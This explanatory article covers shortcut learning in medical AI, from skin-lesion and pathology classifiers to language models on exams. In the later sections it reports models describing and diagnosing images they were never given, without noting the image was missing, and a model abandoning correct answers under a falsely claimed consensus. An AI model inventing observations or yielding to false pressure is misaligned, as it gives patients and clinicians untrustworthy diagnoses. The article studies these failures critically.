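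The inner layers matter because shortcuts appear at different depths in a network. In the team's tests, image noise made a network overconfident in its earliest layers, while a small square in the image mostly did so in later layers. The method worked far less well when the student had to match only the teacher's final answers.

Researchers planted shortcuts that matched the diagnosis perfectly in the training images, then measured the gap in sensitivity between cases where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and cases where it pointed to the wrong one. With noise as the shortcut in skin images, the gap was 100 percentage points for an ordinary network and 7 for the student network. In chest X-rays, the student's gap was still 38 points. On skin images without noise, the AUC was 0.498 for the ordinary network, 0.767 for the student and 0.811 for a network trained on clean images.

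These teachers used 20% of the available data, or 224 pictures for the skin images, though even 56 pictures reduced the bias substantially. If the teacher's own images contained the shortcut, the result depended on how easy the shortcut was to detect. A square whose position varied did little harm when it appeared in 15% of the teacher's images of diseased patients, but noise or a square in a fixed place did some damage at 5%. Whoever chooses the clean images therefore has to know what to look for. The researchers created these shortcuts themselves, so it is unclear how well the method would work on shortcuts that arise in hospitals.

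### Retraining only the last layer

A developer may not need to retrain the whole network to remove a shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) start from the idea that ordinary training produces useful features for the real task as well as features for the shortcut. The last layer weights these features, so they retrain only that layer, using a small set of images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

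Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on skin images with coloured patches. Their balanced set contained only 240 images. None of the malignant images originally had a patch, so they digitally added patches to half of them.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
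| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| All | 90.1% | 87.4% |

After retraining on the balanced set, the network detected many more cancers but also raised many more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. These results are weak evidence that retraining removed a shortcut. Before retraining, adding a patch made almost no difference to how many cancers the network detected, so patches were apparently not the reason it missed them. The balanced set also contained as many malignant images as benign ones, which would make the network call more lesions malignant regardless of how it treated patches.

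After retraining, the network detected more cancers when a patch was present than when it was absent. It may have learned a new shortcut. All the patches beside malignant lesions had been added digitally, while those beside benign lesions were real, so a network that could tell digital patches from real ones could use that difference to recognise cancer easily.

Le and colleagues concluded from heat maps that the retrained network still responded to patches in some images. They found that some features responded to both the lesion and the patch, and the last layer cannot use the lesion response in such a feature without the patch response. Useful information may also be lost before it reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrained a classifier on features selected from every layer, which improved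 worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### When removal backfires

Most of these methods need someone to name the shortcut and label it in the images. Software can reduce the labeling. Nadir's team had an expert label a few examples, then gave every other image the label of the examples it most resembled. But someone still has to know that devices or rulers are the problem.

Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) showed this in networks that classify everyday photographs. If a ruler and a camera's colour tint both predict cancer, a network that can no longer use the ruler may rely more on the tint. Medical datasets often contain several such signals, as the early COVID-19 X-rays did, so developers need to test a repaired network for other shortcuts as well as the one they removed.

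Successfully removing a shortcut can lower a network's accuracy on the ordinary held-out test, so a developer who relies on that test can end up rejecting the better network. In the brain-scan experiment, MIMM-X lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 84.2% on held-out scans with the same misleading links as the training data, but tripled it on scans with those links reversed.

Sometimes, though, the loss of accuracy is real, because the suppressed signal carried medical information, as age does for skin cancer. Boland and colleagues warn that disentanglement often assumes the unwanted feature is entirely irrelevant to the disease, which may not be true.

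### Why these methods can't repair the asthma pattern

All these methods weaken the link between a signal and the label, but they assume that the label is right. For skin cancer that is usually reasonable, because a biopsy gives the same result whether or not the photograph included a ruler. The pneumonia labels, however, record which patients died under hospital care, so they don't show who would have died if sent home.

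If developers reweighted the records in the invented asthma example until asthma no longer predicted survival, the model would give patients with asthma about the same risk as everyone else, roughly 10%, although their actual risk at home would still be 25%. Forcing the model's features to carry no information about asthma would have much the same effect.

Using a specialist teacher or retraining the last layer would require a small set of records with the right answers. In this case, those would be records of patients with asthma who stayed at home, and the hospital database has none. Editing the asthma term in a GA2M by hand is limited by the same lack of records.

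## Do general-purpose AI models take shortcuts on medical tests too?

The classifiers described so far each did one job, such as labelling skin lesions or predicting deaths from pneumonia. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can answer questions about any disease, and vision-language models can also take in images. Developers often demonstrate these models' medical ability with multiple-choice exams, and the scores are very high. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions. The best two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, correctly answered 94.7% of the questions on MedQA, which are drawn from the US medical licensing exam. Human experts score lower.

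Medical exams also contain shortcuts. The correct option may be longer than the others because its writer took care to make it strictly true. The model's training text may have included the question and its answer. A question about an X-ray may describe the patient so fully that a model can answer it without the X-ray.

A ruler can appear beside a real patient's mole and push a classifier towards the wrong answer, but a cue in an exam's answer options can't mislead a model in a clinic, where there are no such options. It can still inflate the model's exam score, so a hospital may trust the model too much. A general-purpose model is also unlikely to learn the asthma mistake from exams, because the answer key records what doctors recommend, not which patients survived. It could still learn that mistake if a hospital retrained it on the hospital's own records of deaths.

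### Cues in the wording

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, measured how much some of these cues affect accuracy. They used an AI model to make small edits to the answer options of exam questions with images, without changing the image or the correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the edits removed a difference in length or detail that had made the correct option stand out. It fell by 4.8 points where only the correct option had specified something like a location or direction, and by 3.5 points where wrong options had contained giveaway words such as "always" or "never".

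After the length edits, models chose the edited wrong option 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options slightly less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder overall, the extra errors should have spread across all the wrong options. But an edit may also have made a wrong option more medically plausible, so length may not account for the whole drop in accuracy.

The wording of a question can also give away the answer. A question that mentions scissors, for example, suggests that the surgeon is cutting something. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested models on questions about images from operations. Small changes to the wording, such as replacing an instrument's name with "tool", caused large drops in accuracy, though the image and the right answer stayed the same.

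### Changing or removing the answer options

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions.

DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Llama 3.3 dropped from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 26 and 37 points. Newer models have since replaced all six.

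Bedi and colleagues expect too much when they argue that a model that reasons through the case should do equally well on both versions. Answering the original question only requires knowing which option is best, while choosing "None of the other answers" requires confidence that every remaining option is wrong, and a good doctor might hesitate too. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how many points they would have lost. The models may also have learned that "none" is rarely the right answer in an exam, which would be a shortcut about exams rather than medicine.

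Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made the same replacement in a much larger set of questions, along with three other changes. For example, some questions now required a list of every correct statement, and others had no options at all. The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. These drops reflect all four changes together, and some of the changes make a test harder for anybody, since a list counted as correct only if it matched the key exactly.

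Nananukul and Kejriwal tested newer models, withheld the options altogether, and had another AI model grade the answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses can explain part of the drop. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 63.2%, so guessing accounts for about 12 of the 31 points. Options also let a model rule out wrong answers, and some questions have more than one reasonable answer without them. In the Polish study, a senior physician who reviewed disputed grades found answers that fitted a valid reading of the open question but didn't match the answer key.

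The models' scores don't seem to depend heavily on memorized questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, which suggests that they had seen some of the questions before. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct. This is only indirect evidence, since a model may have learned from a question without being able to reproduce it.

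### Answering without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on image quizzes from the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They removed images, changed the answer options and swapped one image for another. The table gives the results for GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Change | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
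|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, *JAMA* | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, NEJM questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175 without images, all wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| The same 175 with images, all wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped so that a different option becomes correct | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

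Most of the *JAMA* questions can evidently be answered from the text, so the result reflects the quiz more than GPT-5. The 175 NEJM questions are a better test of the model because clinicians had agreed that they couldn't be answered without the image. A model without it should have scored about 20%, the level of guessing. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, and fell to 20% only when the original wrong options were gone. Either the options together contained clues to the answer, or GPT-5 had seen the same set before and memorized which was right.

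GPT-4o scored 3.4% on these questions without images because it usually refused to answer. A doctor would want it to refuse, but refusals count as wrong answers in an accuracy score.

Slightly newer models had the same problem. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six sets of questions when the images were removed. The share varied a good deal. On one set of 2,000 medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 65.5% with them, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% and 77.8%. Gemini 3 Pro gained much more from the images, which its overall score alone would not have shown.

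The team then trained a small language model that could not process images. It learned from the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Both sets of questions came from the same collection, so the patterns it learned in training also helped it on the held-out questions, just as relying on rulers helps an image model when the training and test images share the same ruler pattern.

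Asadi and colleagues also asked the models about images they had not supplied. More than 60% of the time, the models described the images confidently without mentioning that anything was missing. Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed serious conditions, such as melanoma or a heart attack. This fault could do harm outside an exam, because a patient whose photograph failed to upload might still get a diagnosis.

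One remedy is to build tests that models can't pass without seeing the images. Wang and colleagues filtered and edited existing questions until they had 1,000 on which models scored only 5.2% without the image. With the image, the models scored 26.6%, compared with 62.6% on the original collections. But 5.2% is far below what guessing should give, so the filtering probably favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer. The low score with images partly reflects that choice of questions, so it is a poor measure of how well the models read images.

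### Swapping the image

As with the hidden skin lesions, a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when one is provided. Swapping the image is a better test, because a model that uses the image should change its answer.

Gu and colleagues present GPT-5's drop from 83.3% to 51.7% after the swap as a sign of brittleness, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read than the originals. The same scores also show that GPT-5 was using the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right on only one, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have answered both versions correctly for at least 35% of the questions. GPT-4o's scores, 36.7% and 41.7%, add up to less than 100%, so they don't show that it used the images.

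The results for chest X-rays are worse. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from a public collection. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Another changed its answers when the image changed, but not in line with the correct answer. Four others used the image, but when the team swapped in an X-ray with the opposite finding, these models still repeated about half of the answers they had previously got right. A medical language model given only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models given the X-rays.

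A model's confidence doesn't reveal which answers came from the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the X-ray. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), researchers gave a model 60 Italian exam questions, with either the real image or a blank one, and then argued against its answers. When they falsely claimed a consensus for another option, the model changed its answer 94.4% of the time with the real image and 98.1% with the blank. It had remarked on the blank image in 35 of the 60 questions but declined to answer six at most.

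### When context is good medicine

As an example of shortcut learning, Gu and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a cough and fever instead of from the X-ray. Doctors also rightly count a cough and fever as evidence of pneumonia. The shortcut is a problem only if someone presents the model's score as proof that it can read X-rays, or if the model keeps its diagnosis when the X-ray contradicts it.

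Wang and colleagues accept much of this argument. In their view, whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the question. A question may be about the chest tube itself, for example, or a patient's age may be essential to the diagnosis. Among 1,347 cases with possible clues from devices or other traces of treatment, they confirmed only nine as shortcut risks.

There is also good evidence that these models know a lot of medicine. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. Three did significantly worse on questions with images than on those without, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on both. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that rewording a case changed four leading models' judgement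 of what was most urgent only about 5% of the time.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on 29 standardised cases, revealing each case in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Given all the relevant information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, Technology Networks reports, but they did consistently worse at the earlier step of listing what might be wrong. A complete case includes the results of tests that a doctor thought worth ordering, so the models, like the sepsis alerts, did best once clinicians had done much of the diagnostic work.

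### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

Large models for tissue slides have a problem much closer to the original ruler example. Developers train a pathology foundation model on a huge set of unlabelled slide images to turn any image into a list of numbers. Other teams can then train a small classifier on those numbers for a particular task, using far fewer labelled slides. But the numbers also reflect how each hospital stains and scans its tissue.

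In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 pathology models on 20,400 small images of tissue. A simple classifier using the models' numerical outputs could tell tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy and identify the hospital each image came from with 91% to 100% accuracy. It also identified the hospital with 91% accuracy using the outputs of a network trained only on ordinary photographs, so the hospital's traces must be easy to detect in the images.

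To find out which signal dominates, the team calculated a margin for each image:

margin = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

Here d₁ is the average distance from an image to the five most similar images with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and d₂ is the average distance to the five most similar images with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. If d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A positive margin means the diagnosis matters more than the hospital, and a negative margin means the reverse. The typical margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models. Even in Virchow2, one of the two best models, 12.9% of images had a margin of zero or less. In the worst model, Hibou-L, 99.3% did.

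The team then introduced a shortcut by training small classifiers on data in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly. Foundation models with lower margins generally lost more accuracy. In a separate test of four models that process whole slides of prostate tissue, the shortcut reduced above-chance performance by 6.5% to 24.5%, averaged over the shortcut strengths tested.

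These models are improving. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found only one model that represented cancer type more strongly than the hospital a slide came from. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training made every model tested less sensitive to the hospital, with little loss of information about the tissue. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found several foundation models encouragingly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with different staining. These improvements wouldn't help a model that confuses linked tumour markers, because staining and scanning don't cause those links.
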